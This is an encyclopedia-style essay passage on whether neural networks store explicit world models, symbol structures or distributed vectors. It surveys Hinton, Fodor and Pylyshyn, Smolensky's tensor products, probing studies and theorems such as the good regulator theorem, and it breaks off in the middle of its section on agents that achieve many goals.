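# Whether neural networks learn explicit world models or distributed vector representations

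## What the dispute is about

An artificial neural network is a computer program that acquires a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its builders can read every number inside it, but researchers disagree about how a trained network stores what it has learned. Some look for language-like symbols, or for a structured model of whatever the network deals with. Others say there are only connection strengths and patterns of activity, which general-purpose units acquire by learning. Part of the disagreement is over terminology. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes heated conversations in which it was unclear what anybody was arguing about.

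### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of simple computing units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength, or weight, of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and outputs a number that depends on the sum. A common rule is to output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Under this rule, a unit that receives 1, 0 and 2 over connections with weights 0.5, −3 and 0.25 gets a sum of 1 and outputs 1. Units are usually arranged in layers, each feeding the next. An image or a coded sentence enters at the first layer, and an answer leaves at the last.

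The weights start out random. During training, a separate procedure runs the network on an example, compares its output with the desired one, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error. It then moves each weight a tiny step in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next example. For a language model, the desired output is the next word, or piece of a word, in some text. After a great many of these corrections, training stops, and the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

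A trained network contains two sets of numbers, its weights and the outputs of its units. The weights stay the same whatever the input and are the network's long-term store. The outputs change with every input, and the list of outputs from a group of units for one input is an activation vector. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains the usual geometric picture, in which each unit has its own axis and the activity of a layer of *n* units is a single point in an *n*-dimensional space. Researchers can then ask which inputs produce nearby points, or which direction in the space corresponds to a change in the input.

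*Distributed Representations*, a 1986 book chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, argues that a pattern of activity exists in a network only while it is active. The weights allow the network to re-create the pattern from a suitable cue, and because each weight helps to store many patterns, no item has its own location. On this account, remembering is a kind of plausible reconstruction, with no sharp line between a genuine memory and a confabulation. The question "does the network contain this fact?" also becomes ambiguous, because the fact may be present in the current activity or only in the weights' capacity to produce that activity.

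### Local and distributed representation

The obvious way for a network to represent chimpanzees, gorillas and onions is to give each its own unit. This is called a local representation, and it is appealing because a person can read the wiring diagram. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns, so no single unit stands for chimpanzees.

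Hinton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions. That person will probably then think it more likely that gorillas like onions too. In a network with local representations, learning this fact changes only the weights on the chimpanzee unit's connections, so the designer has to add a mechanism for generalising to gorillas, such as letting activity spread between units for similar things. Distributed representations need no added mechanism, because the gorilla pattern shares units with the chimpanzee pattern, so the same weight changes affect both.

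In an invented example, every ape activates the same three units plus one unit of its own, and the score for "likes onions" is the sum of the weights from the active units. All weights start at zero. Training on the fact that chimpanzees like onions adds 0.1 to each of the four weights in use, which raises the chimpanzee score to 0.4 and the gorilla score to 0.3, even though the network was not trained on gorillas. The network is then trained on the facts that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, and each fact subtracts 0.04 from the four weights in use. The three shared weights fall to 0.02 each, so the gorilla score drops to 0.06, slightly above its starting value. The chimpanzee score drops to 0.16, most of which now comes from the unit that only chimpanzees activate. The network now associates liking onions mainly with chimpanzees, though it contains no explicit rule about exceptions.

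The same overlap does harm when the facts are unrelated, but a small simulation by Hinton and colleagues showed that distributed representations can still store such facts. Their network linked 20 three-letter strings to 20 randomly chosen "meanings" through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. After long training it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas a network with one unit per word would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

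A combination of active units can identify one feature precisely even if each unit responds to a wide zone of possible features. According to the chapter's calculation, doubling the radius of the zones makes the code for a six-dimensional feature 32 times as accurate, provided that few features are present at once.

Distributed patterns poorly represent which values belong together. Suppose one group of units encodes a dot's horizontal position and another group encodes its vertical position. With two dots on the screen, two units are active in each group, and the activity doesn't show which horizontal value belongs with which vertical one. This is an example of the variable binding problem, the problem of keeping track of which value belongs to which role or name. A conventional computer solves it by storing each dot's two coordinates together in one record.

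### Symbol structures

Such records belong to an older approach to artificial intelligence, whose classic statement is Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined symbols as physical patterns that can occur as parts of larger expressions, or symbol structures, whose parts are physically related, for example by being next to each other. A physical symbol system holds a collection of these structures, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Necessary" is the strong part of the claim, because it means that any system that shows general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false.

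The corresponding claim about minds is the language of thought hypothesis, that thinking consists largely of inferences over sentences in an internal formal language. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, list six properties that typically occur together in a language-like format. The two that matter most for neural networks are discrete constituents and role-filler independence. The phrase "a red dog" has discrete constituents because one can delete "red" and leave the rest intact, whereas in a picture of a red dog, the red part is also the dog-shaped part. Role-filler independence means that "Abdel" is the same constituent whether Abdel drives Louise or Louise drives Abdel. The other four properties are predicates that apply to arguments, logical operators such as "not", inferences that depend on the form of a thought, and abstract content. Fodor and Pylyshyn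 infer a language-like format from systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise.

### World models

Researchers also look inside networks for a model of the world. They commonly trace this idea to the psychologist Craik, whose book *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) proposed that people and animals have in their heads a "small-scale model" of the world around them and of what they might do in it. He defined a model as any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea but combine oscillations so that the total rises and falls as the tide does. Using a model takes three steps: translate the outside process into the model's terms, let the model run, and translate the result back. An engineer can use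 this method to test a bridge in thought before any train crosses it.

Early AI programmers built world models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about blocks on a table by consulting a rudimentary "block world". Handcrafted models did not work in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Interest returned with neural networks that might build their own models during training.

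*Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), by the AI company World Labs, notes that people now apply "world model" to systems that output pictures, states or actions. It explains three terms from robotics that help distinguish these uses. The state is the complete description of what is going on at a given moment, an observation is the partial view of it that reaches an agent, and an action is what the agent does in response. A chess position is a state in a convenient form, since it determines which moves are legal next (with a few extras such as castling rights).

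*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes two main senses of "world model" behind this variety. In the first, a world model is an internal representation of the current state of the world, including what the agent cannot directly see. In the second, it simulates what would happen next. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, a video generator may produce realistic futures but lose track of an object that has gone out of view, while a system with a compact and accurate estimate of the state may produce terrible images.

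Jacob Andreas of MIT treats the contrast as a scale, which Melanie Mitchell illustrates with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The lowest level is a lookup table of memorised answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can also show where they will be tomorrow. Predicting how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. When two people disagree about whether a language model "has a world model", one may well be thinking of a map and the other of a simulator.

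### A definition that experimenters can check

Li and colleagues settle for the map. Their definition concerns the current state only and leaves the effects of actions to later work. They illustrate it with a hypothetical network that drives a robot vacuum cleaner, and it has the following parts:

- The world, *W*, is the real living room with everything in it.
- The observation function, *α*, is the camera, which turns a state *w* of the room into an image, *α(w)*.
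- The network turns the image into commands for the motors. Cut it in two at some layer. The front part, *f₁*, turns the image into an activation vector, and the back part, *f₂*, turns that vector into the commands.
- The model, *M*, is the robot's place on a simple floor plan. A function *φ* takes the real room to that place, as a person with a tape measure might.
- A map *g* takes activation vectors to places on the floor plan.

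The network contains the world model *M* if *g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)* for every state *w* of the room. That is, photographing the room, feeding the picture into the network and applying *g* to the activation vector gives the same spot on the floor plan as measuring the room.

Both *g* and *φ* must be simple. If *g* could be any function, one could choose it arbitrarily and call its output the model. A very complicated *g* might also do the image analysis itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. Experimenters therefore usually require *g* to be linear, so that each floor-plan coordinate is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. They fit this map, called a probe, to activation vectors recorded for many known states.

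Even a simple *g* can succeed for trivial reasons, so the paper adds conditions to exclude them. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple map gets *M* straight from the input. If a weighted sum of raw pixels already gave the robot's position, we would learn nothing about the network by finding the position inside it. This condition is stricter than it seems, because plain counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of some facts about the world, including geography. Training may therefore contribute less to a linear map of the world inside a language model than it appears to. Similarly, raw readings from a physical system can be enough to reconstruct its dynamics. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough for a system with *n* dimensions.

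A world model is "emergent" if, in addition, no simple map gets *M* from the output. A network whose job is to report the robot's position must have the position inside it somewhere, and nobody should be surprised to find it there. (The word has nothing to do here with abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

The "causal" condition requires the network to use the model in producing its output. A network might carry the robot's position in some of its units while the back part computes the motor commands entirely from others. To rule this out, experimenters intervene by changing the activation vector and checking whether the output changes as the model predicts. Li and colleagues take their example from Alec Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one unit whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.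 The network wrote positive text when they held that unit at one and negative text when they held it at zero. The unit does not determine the next character by itself, so the model is causal but incomplete. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete model inside a system like ChatGPT.

Philosophers have reached a similar requirement through a different argument. Williams defines a structural correspondence as a mapping under which relations among a system's internal states preserve relations among things outside it, and he points out that such correspondences can be found nearly everywhere. One counts as representation only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. He adds a difficulty that applies particularly to models trained only on text. Their vectors may match the structure of the world only because they match patterns in language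 that reflect it, and the model may be using only those patterns.

Good behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient under this definition. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Other researchers define world models by behaviour, so the same network can have a world model under one definition but not the other.

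Real networks will satisfy the equation only approximately, so a network may track the state to some extent and also rely on heuristics, narrow rules that work on part of the data. Mitchell describes an image classifier that tended to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because training photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. Li and colleagues say a network trained on the board game Othello probably combines state tracking and heuristics. They also allow for "local" world models, which work only for some inputs and are unrelated to local representation, and they suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

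### Format, content and origin

The dispute consists of three questions. The first, about format, is whether the network's internal states are symbol structures or vectors without separable parts. The second, about content, is whether anything inside the network tracks the state of the world or the network only uses a large set of heuristics. The third, about origin, is whether the designers built the structure in or the network learned it.

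Answering one of these questions leaves the others open, though people often conflate them. SHRDLU had symbols and a world model, both written by its programmer rather than learned. A list of hand-written if-then rules about rulers and lesions would be symbolic but would not track anything. The vacuum cleaner's network could learn an accurate floor plan in entirely distributed form, with each coordinate spread over hundreds of units and no unit standing for "left" or "near the sofa". The linear map *g* would still recover the plan. The Amazon unit satisfies the same definition with a local representation. A successful probe is therefore evidence about the content of a representation but provides very little evidence about its format.

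The public argument about language models is mostly about what they represent. Mitchell quotes the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who asserts that a network trained to predict the next word learns a compressed and usable representation of the world behind the text. She places Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati on the opposing side, which holds that such systems perform approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store. According to Quanta Magazine, however, LeCun also thinks that AI systems need world models and that a new architecture will have to provide the scaffolding for them, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are betting that world models will form on their own given enough varied data. This part of the dispute is about how world models arise. A similar question arises about the language of thought, which tends to be treated as necessarily innate because its defenders have often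 claimed that it is. Yet nothing in the definition of a symbol structure prevents a network from learning to use one.

In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues warn against treating distributed representations as a rival to symbolic schemes such as semantic networks, which store knowledge as labelled links between concepts. They prefer to see distributed representations as one way of implementing those schemes in parallel hardware. Craik also saw no conflict between thinking of neural patterns as symbols and thinking of thought as modelling. If distributed representations can implement symbolic schemes, then finding vectors inside a network is not evidence against symbols, because the network would contain vectors either way.

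The chapter adds, though, that distributed patterns have properties of their own, such as automatic generalisation to similar cases, and that the symbolic description may capture only the coarse features of what the network does. A purely symbolic account of the simulated word network would list 20 strings with their meanings. That list would be nearly perfect for the intact network, but it couldn't be used to predict that damage to one unit should cause a few errors across several words. Much of the later argument is about how much this limitation matters.

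## Whether structured thought needs symbols

The best-known argument that thinking requires symbol structures comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). The paper criticises connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks such as those of Hinton and colleagues. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain is a network of nerve cells, but they rejected networks as a theory of thought because they believed that a network without symbol structures cannot explain some ordinary facts about what people can think.

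Their own theory was the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that a person who believes that John loves Mary has a sentence with that meaning somewhere in the physical state of the brain. The sentence is not in English or any other spoken language, and Matthew Katz points out in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that nobody can observe it by introspection.

### What counts as a symbol system

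Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system "classical" if it meets two conditions. First, its complex representations must have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole must depend on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Second, its processes must respond to that structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean this literally, so the parts must correspond to physical states of the brain, and their arrangement must help cause what the system does next.

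Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compare two toy machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape and one rule, which writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape. Because the rule applies to any P and Q, it also works for "C and D", and for cases where P is itself a long formula. The network has a unit labelled "A and B" with a connection to a unit labelled "A", so activity in the first produces activity in the second. The first unit does not contain the second, even though its label contains the letter A. The labels are only there for human readers, and swapping them would not change how the network behaves. To infer "C" from "C and D", the network would need two more units and another connection.

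Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that replacing each unit with a pattern over many units would change nothing. A pattern has many physical parts, but the parts need not mean anything on their own.

### Productivity and systematicity

A speaker of English can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, an ability called productivity. A finite system can achieve this by building expressions from smaller ones, using rules that can apply again to their own results. People often understand longer sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that their knowledge of the language covers more sentences than their memory usually lets them understand. Similarly, adding tape to a computer gives it more memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the machine.

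The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland denied that unlimited capacity is essential to human thought. They noted that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other nested sentences are easy, such as those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But they preferred not to rest their case on unlimited capacity, an idealization that their opponents rejected.

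Their main argument uses systematicity, which involves no infinities. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A tourist with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that most animal thinking is systematic too. If an animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, it should be able to learn the reverse. The argument runs as follows:

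1. The ability to think a thought comes with the ability to think certain related thoughts.
2. The explanation is that related thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. Representations in a network can activate or inhibit one another, but none is part of another.
4. Networks therefore do not explain systematicity, and the mind is not a network at the level of thought.

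A connectionist could reply by building a network whose representations do have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that this is possible, since a network can carry out the steps of any ordinary computer. But they said that such a network would only implement a symbol system, as a chip implements a program. A VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network of elements that pass on activity, they pointed out, and this reveals very little about how its programs work. Connectionists therefore faced a dilemma, because networks without structured parts could not explain systematicity, and networks with them were no alternative to the language of thought.

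Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a gap in this reasoning. If the argument worked as written, it would show that no network can have structured representations, but everyone agrees that a network implementing a computer can. He traced the mistake to the step from local to distributed representation. A pattern over many units need not have meaningful parts, but the argument requires that it cannot have them. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also objected that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure.

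Fodor and Pylyshyn examined a network with a separate feature for each combination of a person and a role. It represents "John loves Mary" as the set John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, where the agent is whoever acts and the patient is whoever the action affects. This scheme cannot distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both have the same features. More specific features, such as "agent of loving Mary", would prevent the confusion, but the network would need about as many features as the language has sentences. The psychologist George Miller once estimated that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The scheme also leaves systematicity unexplained, because John-agent and John-patient have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels.

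### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990) gave the main reply in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. His method assigns a vector to each role in a structure and to each filler, the thing that occupies a role. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. If the vectors have *n* and *m* numbers, the result is an *n* × *m* table called the tensor product (or, for two vectors, the outer product). The sum of these tables represents the whole structure.

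Suppose the vector for John is (1, 0) and the vector for Mary is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both add up to (1, 1), so the sum doesn't show who loves whom. Now let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role be (0, 1).

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Mary as patient | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
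| Sum: "John loves Mary" | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Mary as agent | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| John as patient | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sum: "Mary loves John" | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two sentences now have different tables. We can find the agent by multiplying each row by the agent vector, number by number, and adding up the products in each row. For "John loves Mary", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is John. The same calculation on "Mary loves John" gives (0, 1), which is Mary. Ordinary units can do this because it only requires adding up weighted inputs.

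With these vectors, each number in the table acts like one of the combined features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. For instance, the top left number is 1 only when John is the agent. Smolensky notes that nearly all earlier schemes are special cases of his. The general method also allows role vectors to overlap, as in a distributed representation.

Suppose that the patient role is (0.6, 0.8) instead. The table for "John loves Mary" then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Querying it with the agent role as before gives (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary, an interference called crosstalk. John is still the closest name, so a network that chose the best match would answer correctly. The query (1, −0.75) removes the crosstalk completely, because its dot product is 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role. Applying it to the table gives exactly (1, 0), which is John.

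A query like this exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Two units have room for only two such roles, so adding a third role to the example, such as the place where something happens, would make some crosstalk unavoidable. Smolensky says the representation "saturates gracefully", meaning that the answers get gradually worse as structures outgrow the network.

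A finished table can itself fill a role in a larger structure. To represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the network binds one clause to a "first clause" role and the other to a "second clause" role, which keeps the two pairs of names separate. The drawback is that the table grows with each level of nesting. With 100 units for fillers and 10 for roles, a simple clause takes 1,000 units, a clause inside a clause takes 10,000, and one more level takes 100,000.

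Tensor products also suggest an explanation of systematicity. The same John vector goes into every structure that involves John, so a network that can bind John to the agent role and Mary to the patient role has everything it needs to bind them the other way round.

Smolensky rejected the idea that this is mere implementation. He thought a network that only carried out symbolic rules might be faster and tolerate more damage than other symbolic programs, but would be just as brittle. In his view, a network should process the vector for a sentence as it processes any other vector, with many soft constraints acting at once, and symbol manipulation only approximately describes the result. He compared this with particle physics, where discrete particle types exist within continuous spaces of states.

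### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that tensor products do not have parts in the relevant sense. Aydede's *Language of Thought* quotes their condition that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. The word "John" meets this condition in the written sentence "John loves Mary", because nobody can write the sentence without writing "John". When a network represents the sentence as a tensor product with overlapping vectors, there may be no group of units that shows the pattern for John. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that an absent part cannot cause anything, so the network's processes cannot be responding to it.

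The worked example partly supports them. The original table for "John loves Mary", with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), can also be made from different parts. Binding (0.6, 0.8) to itself gives the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Binding (0.8, −0.6) to itself gives (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). Adding these two tables gives the original table, so the four numbers alone don't determine that John and Mary are the real parts.

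However, a process can respond to structure without first separating it into parts. With the overlapping roles, replacing each row (*x*, *y*) with (0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, 0.8*x* − 0.6*y*) swaps the agent and the patient. The rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) become (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which is the table for "Mary loves John". The same rule works for any two names and doesn't require identifying the agent.

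Chalmers showed something similar in networks that learned their own representations. He used 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and the 125 matching passives. A compression network learned to encode each sentence as 13 numbers and to reconstruct the sentence from them. Chalmers then trained a separate network on 75 of the pairs to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. It converted all 50 remaining sentences correctly, and a network trained in the opposite direction did equally well.

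This result counts against the claim that only explicit parts can support structure-sensitive processing. The test was limited, though, because every sentence had the same form, and the compression network had already been trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test. Chalmers did not offer it as a realistic model of learning, since people can learn to form the passive without hearing more than half of all possible sentences.

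Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that even if a network can be systematic, it can equally well be wired so that it can represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". They thought that the systematicity of human thought is a law, and that a theory should explain why it has to hold. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He thought the important question was whether normal development reliably produces a systematic mind, and he admitted that connectionists had no account of that development. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if the objection were sound. Symbol systems have a similar problem, since a programmer could write a grammar that allows John as an agent but never as a patient.

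Aydede disagreed with both camps. He argued that the language of thought hypothesis requires structured representations and processes that respond to their structure, but doesn't specify how a physical system must provide them. If Smolensky's or Chalmers's networks meet those conditions, they are examples of a language of thought, and potentially exciting ones. On this reading, the two sides disagree much less about how such networks work than about whether a language of thought must, by definition, have explicit parts. Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) described Smolensky's vectors as encoding classical trees, but still held that his solution failed.

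Chalmers also questioned why implementing a classical system should count as a defeat for connectionism. Structured thought is only one part of the mind, alongside perception, movement, memory and judgments of similarity. A network model could handle structured thought in a classical way and still be a new theory of the other parts.

### Concepts as vectors

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum revived the case for a language of thought in *The Best Game in Town* (2022). They argued mainly from evidence that six properties of a language-like format, including discrete constituents and role-filler independence, tend to occur together. They found signs of these properties in adult vision and in the reasoning of infants and animals. This is good evidence that some mental representations are structured, but weaker evidence about how the brain implements that structure, because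 a vector code with suitable operations could have the same six properties. If neurons compute with graded quantities, a brain could have language-like representations without processing them as a digital computer would.

*Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) argues for such a code, partly because human concepts are graded in ways that strict definitions do not predict. People are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, and they show similar effects for even numbers, despite their exact definition. Distances between vectors capture this easily, since the vector for "robin" can be closer to the one for "bird" than the vector for "goose" is. Differences between vectors can also capture relations. In some language models, subtracting "car" from "cars" and adding the result to "apple" gives a vector close to "apples", although Piantadosi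 and colleagues acknowledge known flaws in this method.

For structure, they turn to vector symbolic architectures, close relatives of tensor products. One version binds two vectors by multiplying only the numbers in matching positions. If Virginia is (1, 1, −1, −1) and George Washington is (1, −1, 1, −1), the fact that Washington was born in Virginia is (1, −1, −1, 1). Dividing by the Washington vector gives back Virginia. The product is no longer than the original vectors, so nested structures do not grow as they do with tensor products. The network can also store the fact that Lyndon Johnson was born in Texas by adding its vector to the first fact's. Dividing the sum by the Johnson vector then gives Texas plus some noise from the other fact. Four numbers per vector would be far too few for this, but with 10,000 random numbers, the overlap between the noise and any particular state's vector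 would typically be about 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match.

Piantadosi and colleagues also suggest that a vector gets its meaning from its role in a larger computation. A computer can store one half as the pair (1, 2) and three quarters as (3, 4). The 1 in (1, 2) is the numerator only because the program adds pairs by the rule for fractions, which gives (1 × 4 + 3 × 2, 2 × 4), or (10, 8). This helps with the problem that one table can be split into parts in several ways. If later layers read the table with the agent vector, then John is the part the network uses. But whether they do so depends on the particular network, and nobody can tell from the table alone.

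Random vectors are easy to tell apart, but they lose the similarities that made vectors attractive. A random vector for "robin" is no closer to the one for "goose" than to the one for "carburetor". Piantadosi and colleagues regard combining distinctness with similarity as an open problem. Because vectors can also encode trees, logical formulas and even whole programming languages, the claim that concepts are vectors rules out very little. They say it does not conflict with symbolic theories.

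### Looking for symbols in trained networks

Tensor products and vector symbolic architectures prove that a network can represent and use structure if somebody chooses suitable vectors and weights. They don't show that training produces them. Neither does the systematicity of human thought, because a trained network might perform the same tasks in some other way. To find out, researchers can test whether a trained network handles new combinations of familiar parts, or they can examine its activation vectors.

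McCoy (2025), in *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, describes an examination of this kind that he did with Smolensky and others. They trained small networks to turn a list of numbers into words, in the same order or in reverse. In the reversed version, "16 5 40" became "forty five sixteen". An encoder compressed the list into one vector, and a decoder produced the words from that vector. The design did not require the networks to use tensor products.

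The researchers then trained a separate model to imitate the encoder's vectors using only tensor products. This model had a vector for each number and each position. It bound each number's vector to the vector for its position, added up the results and applied a linear map. The researchers tried counting positions from the left, from the right and from both ends. To test the model, they gave its vectors to the original decoder and checked whether the decoder still produced the correct words. The approximation was very strong, and McCoy concludes that the networks had "implicit symbolic structure", calling such representations "vectors that act like symbols".

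This is better evidence than a successful probe, because the decoder had to be able to use the substitute vectors. But a network cannot reverse a list without tracking the position of each number, so the task favours this kind of code. The requirements of processing ordinary text are less uniform, and for networks trained on natural language McCoy reports only that the results are promising.

He also describes a way to bias a network toward structured languages without building in any symbols. The researchers generated many artificial languages from a few operations, such as joining two strings or repeating one, and trained a network to become good at learning new languages of this kind. It could then learn one from a few examples in at most three minutes, whereas a program that searched explicitly for the right grammar took up to seven days. The network could also learn from eight million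 words of English addressed to children, which was not feasible for the other program. The artificial languages were very simple, but the method partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for an explanation of why a network should be systematic. Earlier training can make some kinds of structure much easier to learn, even though the same network with different weights would lack this bias.

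## Theorems on when prediction requires a world model

McCoy's experiments show what training produced in particular networks. Several theorems instead show what any system that performs well must contain, regardless of its design or training. Their definitions of good performance and of a world model differ, and real networks only partly meet their assumptions.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps a system steady despite disturbances, as a cow's brain does with the temperature of its blood. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) describe regulation in terms of what the system does, what the regulator does, and the outcomes they produce together. They call a regulator optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which roughly means that they vary as little as possible. According to their theorem, the simplest optimal regulator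 has one fixed response to each event in the system. They regard this mapping from events to responses as a model of the system, and conclude that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. If it used the response with the more common outcome more often, the outcomes would vary less, so it can't have been optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to one event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome.

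This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it has a fixed response to each temperature, but it cannot predict anything. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the mapping can even be trivial. A regulator that always did the same thing would qualify if no other behaviour gave steadier outcomes.

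The premises also seldom fit neural networks. Training reduces a network's errors, which is different from making outcomes uniform, since a controller that made the same large error every time would have uniform outcomes. Trained networks are rarely optimal, and they are not guaranteed to be the simplest networks that perform as well. The proof also describes a regulator only by its responses, so it does not establish anything about the regulator's internal workings.

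### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt prove a more demanding result, in which the world model is a causal model. A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a score. Somebody then changes the environment, for instance by fixing the value of a variable, and tells the agent about the change. The agent has to decide well without retraining. A doctor faces this problem after moving to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects.

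If the agent decides optimally after every such change, including random mixtures of changes, its decisions determine the causal model of all the variables that influence the score. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect those variables and that no single decision is best in every environment. It also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links.

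The proof uses the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet or dry, without seeing it, and wins a point if it is right. When somebody forces the sprinkler on, the lawn is wet with probability 0.8. An observer who doesn't know this number tells the agent that somebody has forced the sprinkler on with probability *q* and has otherwise dried the lawn completely. The lawn is then wet with probability 0.8*q*, so an optimal agent bets on "wet" once *q* passes 0.625. The observer raises *q* gradually, sees the switch at 0.625, and calculates 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. A similar test with the sprinkler forced off gives a second probability, and if the two differ, the sprinkler affects the lawn.

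This is a substantial amount of knowledge, because ordinary observations usually don't show which of two correlated variables causes the other. But the theorem puts almost no constraint on the format of that knowledge. An agent with a long list of switching points and no causal diagram would make the same decisions. Li and colleagues allow only a simple map from activation vectors to the world model, whereas here the observer asks a great many questions and calculates a model from the answers, so the model may not exist in that form anywhere in the agent.

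The restriction to decisions that do not affect the environment excludes most control tasks. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result in this direction.

### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that act over many steps. It defines a world model as giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, so the model is a simulator rather than a map. The theorem is partly a reply to Brooks, who thought that intelligent behaviour could do without such models.

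The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent sees the complete state and receives goals of up to *n* ordered steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Some goals offer a choice between sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable chance, so *δ* = 0 describes a perfect agent.

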